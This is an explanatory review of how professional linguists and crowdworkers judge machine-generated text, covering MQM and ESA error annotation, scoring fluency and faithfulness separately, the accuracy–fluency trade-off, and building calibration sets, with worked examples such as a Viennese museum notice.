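# Professional linguists as judges of generated text: calibration sets, single annotation, and the limits of rating fluency and faithfulness

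## What professional linguists are asked to judge

In human evaluation of generated text, people read and score what a computer program has written. Machine translation researchers have used this method since the 1960s, and developers of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, now use it for summaries, stories and answers. The scorers, called annotators, range from anonymous workers on online job platforms to career translators. They mostly judge whether a text is well written and whether it matches its source.

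A text can be fluent but unfaithful, or the reverse. Suppose a museum in Vienna puts up a notice in German that means "The museum closes at 4 p.m. on Friday for repairs to the roof. Tickets for Friday evening remain valid until 30 June." Three translation systems each produce an English version.

- Version A: "The museum will stay closed all day on Friday while builders repair its roof. Visitors with evening tickets can claim a refund until 30 June."
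- Version B: "At 4 p.m. on Friday occurs the closing of the museum, for the repairs to roof. Tickets of the evening of Friday keeps their validity until 30 June."
- Version C: "The museum shuts at 4 p.m. on Friday for roof repairs. Tickets for Friday evening stay valid until 30 June."

Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is, whether or not its content is right. Version A is entirely fluent and version B is not. Some of B's faults, such as "tickets … keeps" and "to roof", are grammatical errors, which fall under linguistic correctness, the part of fluency that covers grammar, spelling and word form. "Occurs the closing of the museum" arguably breaks no rule, but no native speaker would write it.

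A text is faithful if the source supports everything in it. Version A is unfaithful in two ways, because the notice announces an early closing, not a full-day closure, and mentions no refund. Version B is awkwardly written but faithful. People who work on translation more often use the term adequacy, meaning how much of the source's meaning the text preserves. A version that read only "The museum closes at 4 p.m. on Friday" would be faithful but would score badly on adequacy because it omits the tickets, though in a summary the same omission might be the right choice. Factuality means being true of the world. If the museum's staff misprinted the notice and the doors really close at 5 p.m., version C is faithful but false, and an annotator who has only the notice cannot know that.

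### The forms a judgement can take

Many studies use a short rating scale. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), which deals with a language of northeast India, three annotators scored 50 translations from 1 to 5, once for adequacy and once for fluency. Direct assessment instead uses a sliding scale from 0 to 100. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose yearly competition sets much of the field's practice, made direct assessment its official method in 2017.

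In a pairwise choice, an annotator judges only which of two texts is better. For *REPA* (2025), a collection of Russian answers written by language models, three native speakers compared two answers to the same query and picked one of four labels: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are bad. They did this separately for each of ten error types and once more overall. The separate judgments are useful because any annotator would prefer version A of the museum notice for its grammar and version B for its content, and an overall preference alone would not show which of the two had decided it.

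Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, make the same complaint about single scores. An annotator who gives one number has already weighed the errors against each other, perhaps in a hurry, and nobody can recover the weights. Their alternative is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European research projects. Under MQM the annotator highlights every error in the text, assigns it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and so on) and grades its severity. In the Freitag and colleagues guidelines, a major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but costs no meaning, and a neutral mark records a mere preference. Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, which is a sentence or short passage. A formula then turns the marks into a penalty, so lower is better:

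score = 5 × (major errors) + 1 × (minor errors) + 0.1 × (minor punctuation errors)

Version B has four minor errors: the stilted opening, the missing article in "to roof", the awkward "tickets of the evening of Friday" and the wrong verb form "keeps". It also has a needless comma after "museum", so it scores 4 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 4.1. Version A has two major errors and scores 2 × 5 = 10, while version C scores 0. A text too garbled to pick out individual errors gets a fixed score of 25.

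These weights have a modest empirical basis. Freitag and colleagues drew 10,000 resampled test sets from their data and counted how often each choice of weights reproduced the full ranking of systems. Weights of 5, 1 and 0.1 did so in 39% of samples for English–German and 28% for Chinese–English. No other weighting that also agreed with a separate ranking by professionals did better. The weights also make an MQM score mostly a measure of accuracy, because 24% of accuracy errors in the English–German data were major, compared with 2% of fluency errors.

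MQM is slow, and its penalty grows with the length of the text. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a passage with two major errors would get twice the penalty if it appeared twice. The paper's method, ESA, drops MQM's error categories and scoring formula. The annotator marks each error as major or minor and then, with the marks still in view, gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. One German system rendered "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the verb for entering data into a form, and the annotator gave it 70. A typical segment took 34 seconds under ESA and 49 under MQM. WMT has since adopted ESA on a large scale. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 383 annotators, 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors in the 2026 evaluation.

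### Who counts as a professional, and what one costs

In this field, a professional linguist is someone who works with language for a living, such as a translator, a reviser or a linguistics graduate. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) concede in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* that there is no standard test for who qualifies. They required a degree in linguistics or translation, substantial industry experience and proof of language proficiency, then tested candidates on correcting machine output and interviewed them. Thirteen people passed. Other teams recruit people with experience in the annotation method. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), for example, relied on 8 to 10 professional translators per language pair who regularly do MQM work. For *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), an outside vendor looked for people fluent in the source language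 and native-level in the target, and used linguists only for rare language pairs where it could find no professional graders.

Taking people's word for their expertise does not work. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Those who had declared themselves experts in English got 68.5% right and the others 69.0%, while students recruited locally got 80.8%. Interpreting pronouns differs from rating text, but the warning about self-description still applies. Being a native speaker may not be enough either. In the Kokborok study, the two trained annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), whereas the figure for an untrained native speaker was 0.13. That figure comes from one person and 50 sentences, so it is weak evidence.

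Professionals cost more than crowdworkers, though the difference is often smaller than expected. Freitag and colleagues paid both groups about the same for scale ratings. Full MQM annotation cost three times as much, so the cost depended more on the type of judgement than on who made it. MQM specialists cost even more. Kocmi and colleagues paid theirs double the hourly wage of ordinary translators, and they estimate that a segment can cost up to ten times as much to annotate with MQM as with direct assessment. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, report paying $144 for three crowdworker ratings of each of 200 stories in English. The same job cost $187.50 with English teachers they knew and $262.50 with teachers they hired through the freelance site Upwork.

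### Two studies from 2021

The case for paying the difference rests largely on two experiments, one in translation and one in story writing.

Freitag and colleagues took ten sets of translations, including human translations, from WMT's 2020 competition for each of two language pairs. There were 1,418 segments for English–German and 2,000 for Chinese–English. For each pair, six professional translators marked errors under MQM, and six others rated the same segments on a scale from 0 to 6. Three professionals saw each segment. Crowdworkers who had passed a proficiency test used the same 0-to-6 scale.

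The ratings on that shared scale are the most useful to compare because the format is the same and the raters differ. For English–German, the professionals gave the three human translations 5.16, 4.90 and 4.32, and the best machine translation 3.95. The crowdworkers rated two machines above the third human translation, and their averages for all ten sets fell between 4.85 and 5.31. The professionals' averages covered a range four times as wide. The third human translation was a deliberately free paraphrase, and crowdworkers seem to prefer a literal translation that they can check word by word. For Chinese–English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine first and one of the two human translations seventh, though some of this disorder may be noise because they gave one rating per segment and the professionals gave three. WMT's 2020 scores for Chinese–English correlated negatively with the MQM ranking,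 but that comparison is less controlled because WMT's crowdworkers compared each output with a reference translation and never saw the Chinese.

Karpinska and colleagues extended the question to open-ended writing. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with a story written by a user, and had GPT-2, an early language model, write another story for each prompt. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and three English teachers rated the stories from 1 to 5. Teachers are not linguists in the narrow sense, but all three had formal training in language teaching and mark prose as part of their job.

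| Average score, human story / GPT-2 story | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one kind of story at a time | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 |
| Crowdworkers, both stories side by side | 3.83 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind of story at a time | 4.50 / 4.56 | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from three runs of the same task on different days. Depending on the day, a researcher could have concluded that GPT-2's stories were about as coherent, or as much to the point, as human ones. The teachers saw a wide gap in both qualities but none in grammar, where GPT-2 was competent. Haste was part of the problem, since on average 42% of the crowd's ratings came from workers who typically spent under 40 seconds on a story. The teachers averaged about 70 seconds on a human story and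 87 on a machine one.

But expertise may not explain the whole gap. The teachers read all 200 human stories first and started on the GPT-2 stories a week later, while each crowd experiment used new workers. Comparison with human stories seems to matter, because crowdworkers also rated GPT-2 lower when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together (middle row). Some of the teachers' advantage probably came from having settled on how to use the scale, which they said took 10 to 20 stories. Three other teachers, from Upwork, also rated the human stories higher, so the result does not depend on the first three teachers. But they worked in the same order, so the replication cannot separate the effect of training from that of practice.

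### What later work adds

Both studies treat human text as better and credit the judges who recognized this. That assumption was safe in 2021 but is less safe now, since the experts in the study by Popov and colleagues scored two machine systems above the human reference for accuracy, though not for fluency. The later evidence therefore relies more on counts of marked errors. On English–Russian translations, WMT's annotators had marked 0.65 errors per segment, while an in-house group of native Russian speakers with advanced English marked 3.34 and the thirteen professionals marked 4.66. Median time per translation rose in the same order, from 34 seconds to about two and a half minutes to more than six minutes.

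Professional training explains at most part of this increase. Most of it came with the in-house group, which had no required degree or translation experience and used nearly the same ESA procedure as WMT. Careful selection, clearer examples and time did a great deal. The professionals also worked under a different and more detailed protocol, so the effect of their training on the remaining increase can't be separated from the effect of the protocol. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, reduced this problem by giving experts and untrained assessors the same protocol. They scored everyone's marks against those of professional linguists, with 100 for a perfect match. Another professional scored 45.5, the assessors 42.8 or 37.7 depending on the set-up, and WMT's annotators 20.6. The untrained assessors came close to the professional, even though using professionals' marks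 as the reference favours professionals.

Kocmi and colleagues, however, provide the strongest evidence that a good procedure can replace an expensive annotator for ranking systems. Bilingual speakers using ESA to compare 13 sets of English–German translations put 94.9% of the pairs in the same order as WMT's high-quality MQM data, the same rate as hired MQM specialists. The specialists marked only 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's MQM annotators had marked 3.37 in the same texts, so a professional background does not guarantee thoroughness.

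Crowdworkers look even less reliable when they judge faithfulness outside translation. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to mark unsupported claims in short hotel summaries, after three pilots and with a bonus for careful work. Only 24% passed the attention checks. In-house experts examined 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. The study had no professional group for comparison, so it does not show how much better linguists would have done.

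Language models have recently changed why developers hire professional linguists. The best set-up in *Beyond Prompts*, which combines the errors marked by three models, finds translation errors as well as experts do at about a twentieth of the cost. But the researchers needed professional linguists to establish what counted as an error and to write the examples that guide the models. One model performed slightly worse with examples from WMT's ordinary annotations than with none. Developers increasingly use professional judgement as the standard for checking cheaper methods, so mistakes in it affect more work than they used to.

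Before such work starts, whoever commissions it has to decide what to score, how to keep the annotators consistent, and how many people should judge each item. Language and content can be scored separately, as in the Kokborok study, or combined in a single figure, in which accuracy tends to outweigh the rest. The six professionals who did the English–German MQM work for Freitag and colleagues had the same training and similar workloads, but their average penalties still ranged from 15% below the group's mean to 23% above it. The budget limits the number of judges per item, since every second opinion on one text uses money that could have bought a first opinion on another.

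## Scoring language and content separately

Researchers scored the language and content of machine translations separately from the start. ALPAC, an American government committee, reported in 1966 on their "intelligibility" and "fidelity". Evaluations for the US defence research agency DARPA in the early 1990s used the terms fluency and adequacy for the same two qualities, and the workshop that became WMT adopted both in 2006. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) shows the annotators' form, which listed the outputs of five systems, each with a scale of 1 to 5 for adequacy and another for fluency.

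That year the organisers compared the method with two alternatives. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) evaluated translations between English and French, German, Spanish and Czech. Annotators gave the two scores, ranked whole sentences and ranked shorter units within sentences. The organisers also recorded how often annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers, and how long each judgement took. Annotators ranked sentences more consistently than they scored them. In 2008 the organisers dropped the two scales, which had been slow to use and inconsistent, and relied on ranking.

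According to Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, scoring language and content separately was difficult partly because there were no widely accepted definitions, which made guidelines hard to write. The two scores also tended to rise and fall together, and many researchers concluded that annotators could hardly tell the two qualities apart, according to Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*. Another explanation is that the systems of the time produced many sentences that were bad in both respects, so even annotators who could tell the qualities apart would have given low scores for both.

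Ranking implicitly merged language and content, as did the single direct assessment score that later replaced it. In 2022 WMT introduced a scale whose labels explicitly combined meaning and grammar, so a higher score meant more of both. No label on such a scale fits version A of the museum notice, which has perfect grammar but the wrong closing time, or version B, which has the opposite problem. Annotators have to compromise, and they may do so differently. ESA's guidance focuses on meaning instead. As Popov and colleagues point out, it describes 0 as no meaning preserved, 33 as some, 66 as most and 100 as perfect, so annotators get almost no help deciding how much clumsy grammar should lower the score.

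### What a combined score hides

Suppose a linguist gives two systems these average scores out of 100 (the figures are invented):

| | Language | Content | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 92 | 72 | 82 |
| System Q | 74 | 90 | 82 |

P and Q both have a combined score of 82. A hospital translating discharge instructions should still choose Q, while a magazine whose editors check every fact might prefer P. If the hospital gives content twice the weight of language, P falls to 78.7 and Q rises to 84.7. Anyone who has the separate scores can reweight them later, which isn't possible with only the combined scores.

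In the English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues, the human translation and the best machine system, Dubformer, had nearly the same average score across accuracy and fluency (83.94 and 83.87). The human translation scored higher on fluency (87.08 to 84.08), and Dubformer scored higher on accuracy (83.65 to 80.81).

In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) took five sets of MQM annotations from WMT's 2023 and 2024 evaluations, sorted the marked errors into adequacy and fluency, and gave each system a separate penalty for each type. In 26% to 33% of all pairs of systems, one system did better on adequacy and the other on fluency. The ordinary MQM score ranked the more adequate system higher in 86% of these pairs on average, but the figure was 55% for English–German in 2024 and 100% for Japanese–Chinese.

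The ordinary score usually agrees with adequacy because the systems differ more in adequacy than in fluency. The score is roughly the sum of the two penalties, so it depends mostly on whichever varies more. Across the five sets, the variance between systems was on average three times as large for adequacy as for fluency. MQM's heavy penalty for major errors accounts for some of this, but so does the choice of systems. Shayegh and colleagues showed this by building artificial systems out of the real translations. One received the most fluent available version of every sentence, the next received the second most fluent, and so on. They built a second series in the same way for adequacy. Among these artificial systems, the ordinary score agreed with adequacy in 74% of the split pairs. A combined score is therefore a poor way to set the weight given to language, because that weight depends partly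 on which systems entered the competition.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

Even when a form has separate scores for fluency and faithfulness, one judgement can influence the other. An annotator who has just found a serious mistranslation may lower the fluency score too. The usual precautions are to define what each score excludes, to have annotators judge fluency before they see the source, and to have different people give the two scores.

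Markle, Iranmanesh and Wein (2025), in *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, took the first two precautions. Uniform Meaning Representation records the meaning of a sentence as a graph, and their models turned such graphs into English or Chinese sentences. Six college students judged the results in their native language on two scales from 1 to 4. The fluency labels were nonsense, poor, good and flawless. For adequacy, the students rated whether none, little, most or all of the meaning had been preserved.

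The adequacy instructions told annotators to disregard grammar and spelling mistakes and added, "This is not a question of fluency." Some sentences were transcripts of speech, and the fluency instructions told annotators not to mark these down for the dashes and dots that stood for pauses. Exclusions like these are worth writing down because, without them, a careful linguist will penalise things that the system was right to reproduce.

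The students scored fluency first, without seeing the reference sentence the text was supposed to match. The order matters because a text is easier to follow when the reader already knows what it is meant to say. "Tickets of the evening of Friday keeps their validity" is much easier to understand after reading the museum's notice. Annotation software can enforce the order by hiding the source until the annotator submits the fluency score, then locking that score.

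Markle and colleagues measured agreement by correlating the annotators' scores in pairs. The average correlation for English was 0.72 for fluency and 0.78 for adequacy, and for Chinese it was 0.55 and 0.64. These figures are respectable, but they only show that the annotators' scores rise and fall together. If one annotator gives five texts 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although they never gave a text the same score. The wide range of quality also helped raise the correlations. In English, the human sentences averaged 3.35 for fluency and one basic model averaged 1.44, a difference almost anyone can notice. Since no group of students worked in the reverse order, the study can't show how much the order contributed. The students also weren't professional linguists.

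Having different people judge the two qualities separates them most strictly, because nobody carries an impression from one task into the other. It may also cost less than expected, since the fluency annotator doesn't need to know the source language, and linguists who know only the target language are easier to find than good bilinguals. But the gap between the two scores becomes hard to interpret. If a system gets 75 for language and 85 for content, its prose may be weaker than its accuracy, or the person who judged the prose may be stricter. Comparisons between systems on the same quality remain sound as long as the same people judge all the systems.

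Gamallo, Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Open Generative Large Language Models for Galician*, separated language from content using yes-or-no questions instead of scales. They cut short 60 Galician passages and had their two models continue each one. Six expert linguists read the opening of a passage followed by either the original continuation or a generated one, and never saw both versions of the same passage. They then marked whether each kind of error was present. A form error was a formal fault, visible to a non-expert, in an otherwise perfectly understandable text. A content error was an incoherence of meaning in an otherwise well-written text. Wrong register, repetition, offensive content and factual mistakes were separate categories.

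| Texts with at least one error | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Original continuation | 27% | 9% |
| Carballo-bloom model | 41% | 28% |
| Carballo-cerebras model | 22% | 28% |

A single count of faulty texts would have hidden the most interesting result, that one model made fewer formal errors than the human writers but its texts were incoherent about three times as often. With 60 passages, its lead on form is only about three texts. Most of the human writers' formal errors were in punctuation, such as five dots instead of three or a stray space, and none were in grammar or spelling. A yes-or-no answer gives a stray space the same weight as a paragraph full of wrong verb endings, so a study of linguistic correctness would do better to count typographical slips separately.

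The definitions also have a gap. Form errors occur in texts that are "perfectly understandable" and content errors in texts that are "well written", so on a literal reading, a text that is both ungrammatical and incoherent has neither kind of error. The linguists presumably ticked both boxes in such cases, but Gamallo and colleagues report no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how consistently the linguists separated the two. It is safer to define each quality by the question it answers, without reference to the other.

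### Rules for borderline cases

Most disputes between the two scores yield to a simple test. The annotator imagines a reader who has only the text. If this reader would notice the fault and still understand what was meant, it belongs under language. If only a comparison with the source reveals it, it belongs under content. A few faults belong under both. The guidelines should settle the common cases in advance, for instance like this:

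| Fault | Language score | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun refers to the wrong person, but the sentence reads normally | Unchanged | Lower |
| Pronoun clashes with its noun, but the reader knows who is meant | Lower | Unchanged |
| Term names a different thing | Unchanged | Lower |
| Term names the right thing in words that nobody in the field uses | Lower | Unchanged |
| Garbled sentence with no recoverable meaning | Lowest | Lowest for adequacy, "cannot judge" for faithfulness |
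| Whole text in the wrong language variety | Lowest, with a flag | As usual |

**Pronouns.** Suppose the museum's director is a woman and the notice apologises on her behalf. "The director apologises for his late announcement" is good English, and a reader can find the mistake only by checking the source. In "Ms Huber apologises for his late announcement", any reader will notice the mismatch, and most will take "his" for a slip. If a reader could reasonably think that Ms Huber is apologising for some man's announcement, the content score should fall too. Shayegh and colleagues use a simpler rule for most of their language pairs and count every gender mismatch as an adequacy error. Annotators can apply that rule faster, but it treats some obvious slips as mistranslations.

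Researchers disagree most about how to classify terminology errors. Lim and colleagues count them all under accuracy. Shayegh and colleagues count a "wrong term" against adequacy in English–Spanish, but a term "inappropriate for context" against fluency in English–German. Comparing fluency scores from two studies is therefore risky even when both used MQM.

Popov and colleagues removed the terminology category. They argue that a wrong term either distorts the meaning, which makes it a mistranslation, or doesn't, in which case it belongs in another category. They also say that annotators rarely agree on what counts as a term. The argument is convincing, but one of their own examples shows that the rule is hard to follow. Their instructions list a word-for-word Russian rendering of "digital rights management" as a mistranslation because Russians usually speak of the *protection* of digital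 rights. By their test, this is a language error, since the phrase names the right thing in unfamiliar words.

If an annotator can work out the meaning of a garbled sentence with some effort, only the language score should be lowered. Popov and colleagues give the example of a Russian headline that was meant to say Rachel Brosnahan would play Lois Lane alongside David Corenswet's Clark Kent, but seemed to say she would play both parts. They class this as a fluency error because readers will guess the correct meaning. But that depends on knowing who Superman is, so the guidelines should also describe the reader the annotator should imagine.

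When nobody can recover a text's meaning, the language score is the lowest possible, and so is the adequacy score, because none of the source's meaning reaches the reader. Lim and colleagues also give both qualities zero, whereas Shayegh and colleagues count such a text as an adequacy error only. Faithfulness is different, because a garbled sentence contains no definite claim that the source could fail to support. An annotator who followed the definition strictly would have to call it faithful, which would reward a system for producing nonsense. A "cannot judge" option, with its total reported separately, avoids this.

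### Egyptian Arabic

In WMT's 2025 evaluation, most of the translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, the everyday language of Egypt, were in the wrong language variety. Many were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arab countries share for news, official documents and most books. Annotators had instructions to treat a text in the wrong language or variety as a single error and score it 0.

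Apple's researchers came across the problem in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, which tested whether language models could replace human annotators. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) repeated the ESA task on the 2025 translations, which covered 14 language pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By convention, 0.667 is the minimum for even tentative conclusions, and the human annotators fell short of it for nearly all language pairs. For Egyptian Arabic, the humans' agreement with each other was above 0.90 on every kind of text, but the models' agreement with them was below zero, meaning the models tended to give high scores where the humans gave low ones.

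The researchers then read a sample of the translations and found that about 60% were in Standard Arabic. The human annotators had scored these 0, as instructed for translations in the wrong variety. The models had the same instruction but scored them high because they were accurate translations. The study treats this as a bias towards the variety more common in the models' training data.

The 60% figure is an estimate, and a slightly circular one. Instead of identifying the variety of every text, the researchers counted the translations that a human annotator had given a score of 0 and a single error mark, and assumed these were in the wrong variety. Some may have failed for other reasons, and the count misses any Standard Arabic text that an annotator scored normally. The sample the researchers read supports their explanation but doesn't establish the percentage.

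The annotators' high alpha could also come just from agreeing on which texts get a 0, since more than half the scores are exactly 0 and the rest are well above that. This is easy to agree on, because an Egyptian reader can tell Standard from Egyptian Arabic at a glance. An alpha calculated over all the texts doesn't measure how well the annotators agreed on the quality of the other 40%.

Separate scores would remove much of the disagreement between humans and models. An accurate translation into Standard Arabic would get a high content score, the lowest language score and a flag for the variety. The models may well have been right about content but failed on the language requirement, and a single score made this look like a disagreement about the whole translation. A developer who sees only a 0 can't tell whether the system mistranslates English or writes the wrong kind of Arabic, and the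 two problems need different fixes.

The flag is needed because a low language score alone could also mean bad grammar. Leaving the language score blank would be worse, since a system could then raise its average by using the wrong variety whenever the right one was difficult. An isolated word from another variety, such as "lorry" in a text for American readers, is an ordinary language error and needs no flag. Shayegh and colleagues likewise classify use of the wrong variety as a fluency problem in their English–Spanish data.

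### Does accuracy come at the cost of fluency?

Two groups of researchers have argued that language and content need separate scores because a translator who is already doing well can improve one only by making the other worse.

Lim and colleagues attribute the old finding that accuracy and fluency scores rise and fall together to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole collection reverses inside each of its parts. Translations of hard source sentences tend to be both less accurate and less fluent than translations of easy ones, so the two scores rise and fall together across a whole test set. Among different translations of the *same* sentence, Lim and colleagues expect one score to fall as the other rises.

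Their theoretical argument uses probabilities. Let x be the source sentence and y a translation. They take p(y), the probability of the translation as a piece of the target language, as a measure of fluency. For accuracy they use p(x|y), the probability of recovering the source from the translation. Bayes' rule then gives, for a fixed source,

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) × p(y)

The left side stands for how good the translation is overall. Among translations that are about equally good, the product on the right is nearly constant, so a version that is twice as fluent must be half as accurate.

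The conclusion follows mainly from the assumption that the candidates are equally good. Suppose a college admits students on the sum of their marks in mathematics and history. Among those who only just get in, the better mathematicians will be the weaker historians, even if the two talents are unrelated. The effect is still real. Annotators who compare several strong systems are judging a group selected in this way, so they should expect the two scores to diverge.

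The human evidence comes mainly from WMT's MQM annotations, which cover 11,219 source segments, each with about ten translations scored out of 25 for accuracy and for fluency. The two scores were positively correlated across the whole collection, at 0.39, but within single segments the correlation was negative more often than not. For example, one German translation of "I issued you a refund of the book" used the plain verb for "gave" and got 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. Another used the exact verb for "issued", in a tense that Germans mostly keep for formal writing, and got 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency. Translations by Russian learners also tended to show a negative correlation within segments, but almost no correlation overall.

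MQM assigns each error only one category, which could produce some of this pattern by itself. If two translations share the same awkward phrase, and the annotator files it under accuracy in one and under fluency in the other, the first loses accuracy points and the second loses fluency points. The scores then show a trade-off even though the translations are equally flawed. Lim and colleagues compared their results with randomly shuffled scores, which rules out chance but not this effect. They also found almost no correlation (0.003 and 0.022) between the strength of a sentence's trade-off in the probabilities and its strength in the human scores, so the formula and the annotators may be measuring different things.

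Flamich and colleagues offer a proof of a more general claim. They call a translation system perfectly natural if nobody could reliably distinguish its output, taken as a whole, from texts originally written in the target language. The system that scores best on some measure of accuracy produces a certain distribution of sentences, with some kinds more common than others. Text written by native speakers also has a distribution, which doesn't depend on what people happen to translate from other languages. The most accurate system would be perfectly natural only if the two distributions matched exactly, which is extremely unlikely.

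Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd. A system that always preserved the teacher's sex would repeat "female teacher" so often that a reader would soon notice that no English writer had produced the text.

A(N) is the best accuracy that any system can reach with a naturalness of at least N. Raising N can only rule out systems, so A(N) never increases. If the measure of distance between the two distributions is convex, as many common ones are, the curve also bends downwards, and each equal gain in naturalness lowers the best possible accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

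The proof establishes less for annotators than the paper's title suggests. It defines naturalness for a system's entire output, and the authors say the definition has no equivalent for a single sentence. Many sentences have a translation that is completely accurate and completely fluent, as version C of the museum notice arguably is. The definition also counts differences in subject matter. English translations of Viennese notices mention Vienna more often than ordinary English notices do, so a reader could identify them as translations even if every sentence were perfect. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing comparison texts on similar subjects, but then the size of the trade-off depends on their choice. The theorem does not give the size of the trade-off, which the authors expect to be mild for closely related languages.

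Their experiments support the theory less than they seem to, because they couldn't have refuted it. A language model wrote 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in WMT's 2024 test set. The researchers then picked the best translation of each sentence under many different weightings of accuracy and naturalness, both measured automatically, and the average scores formed the predicted curve. But choosing the best items from a fixed pool under changing weights always gives a curve of that shape, whatever the items are. The experiments can still show how large the trade-off is for one model and one pair of measures.

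They also plotted real systems by their human MQM scores. Among weaker systems, those that were better on one quality were generally better on the other, but among the best systems, being better on one went with being worse on the other, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. This is the most useful evidence for anyone planning a study, but "best" here means systems that no other system beats on both qualities, so any two of them must differ in opposite directions.

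The trade-off is therefore real for sentences like the one about the teacher, where one language has to express something that the other normally leaves out. It is uncertain how much this matters across ordinary texts, but the case for two scores doesn't depend on it, since real systems already split on more than a quarter of comparisons. However, if the guidelines tell annotators to deduct content points for every missing detail, "My teacher is nice" loses points for being good English, and the rubric itself creates a trade-off. Popov and colleagues told their annotators that a good translation often needs "not maximum but optimal accuracy". In one of their examples, an English passage repeats the phrase "gene-environment interaction" and the Russian version leaves out the repetition. The annotators were to accept the omission, because restoring the phrase would have been a fluency error.

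### What separation costs and where it stops helping

None of these studies timed the same annotators on the same texts with one score and then with two, so the extra time is uncertain. It depends mostly on whether annotators have to read everything twice. Asking for a second score on the same screen adds a few seconds per text, while a separate round for fluency adds a full reading. For 1,000 texts of 100 words each, that reading takes about seven hours at 240 words a minute, not including the time to decide on scores.

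The long annotation times in the study by Popov and colleagues don't show how long it takes to score language and content separately, since the experts also had to assign categories and grade severity on five levels. Yes-or-no questions are probably the quickest option. The Galician linguists took about an hour on average for the whole task, with six kinds of error to consider for each text.

Even good instructions don't separate the judgements completely. Popov and colleagues compared their experts' scores with the number of errors the experts had marked. Accuracy scores had a correlation of −0.65 with errors of meaning and −0.21 with errors of form, where −1 would mean that more errors always went with a lower score. For fluency scores, the figures were −0.27 and −0.61. The experts evidently kept the two judgements largely separate. The weaker correlations may exist because the experts'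 impression of one quality affected their score for the other, or because careless translations contain both kinds of error. The same people marked the errors and then gave the scores, which probably makes the separation look cleaner than it would with independent annotators.

Judging fluency first keeps knowledge of the source from affecting the fluency score, but it doesn't protect the content score, because a confident style can still sway annotators when they check the facts. Scoring fluency separately also doesn't make annotators agree about it. Markle and colleagues' students agreed less on fluency than on adequacy in both languages, and agreement also varies by type of error.

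Two scores also leave open which should count for more. Flamich and colleagues suggest favouring adequacy for legal and scientific documents and allowing literary translation more freedom. Whoever commissions the study should choose the weights before seeing the results, because with two systems like P and Q, someone who chooses the weights afterwards can produce almost any winner.

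## Building a calibration set and training annotators on it

Two linguists can agree that version B of the museum notice is clumsy but accurate, yet one may score its language 40 out of 100 and the other 65. A rubric alone rarely prevents this. Researchers use "calibration" for three ways of dealing with such differences, and many studies need all three.

In a calibration round, annotators train by judging the same items, comparing their answers and discussing where they disagreed. The organisers can then improve the guidelines. A calibration set is a fixed set of items that every annotator judges alone, and it measures how their scoring differs. If one person averages 60 on it and another 75, the texts can't explain the gap, because both people judged the same ones. Score adjustment uses such gaps to correct scores on other items, for instance by taking points off a lenient annotator's scores.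 Some papers use "calibration" differently. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), it means checking a program's verdicts against people's.

A study can't use items that annotators discussed in training to measure how well they agree afterwards. Once they have argued for ten minutes about "tickets of the evening of Friday", they all know how many points to deduct for the phrase and will agree about it if they see it again. They may still disagree about the next clumsy phrase. Scores from before the discussion don't have this problem, but they describe annotators who haven't been trained yet. A study therefore needs one group of items for training and a fresh group for measurement.

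### Choosing the items

*Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) analysed the calibration sets that WMT collected in 2022 for six language pairs. In addition to their ordinary work, all annotators for a pair scored the same 100 segments in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. The organisers had picked passages at random, each with about ten consecutive segments or fewer, translated by one system. Some passages overlapped, so each set contained between 93 and 100 different segments.

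The number of texts a calibration set needs depends on the smallest difference between annotators that it must detect. Suppose the gap between two annotators' scores varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over n texts, their average gap has a standard error of 20/√n, which is 4 points for 25 texts and 2 points for 100. If one annotator is really 5 points more lenient, 25 texts will often fail to show it and 100 usually will. This calculation assumes that the texts are independent. Sentences from the same translated article are not, because a system that gets a term wrong in the first sentence will probably get it wrong in the fifth. A hundred segments from ten passages therefore give less information than a hundred from separate texts. Knowles and Lo leave open how small a useful set can be.

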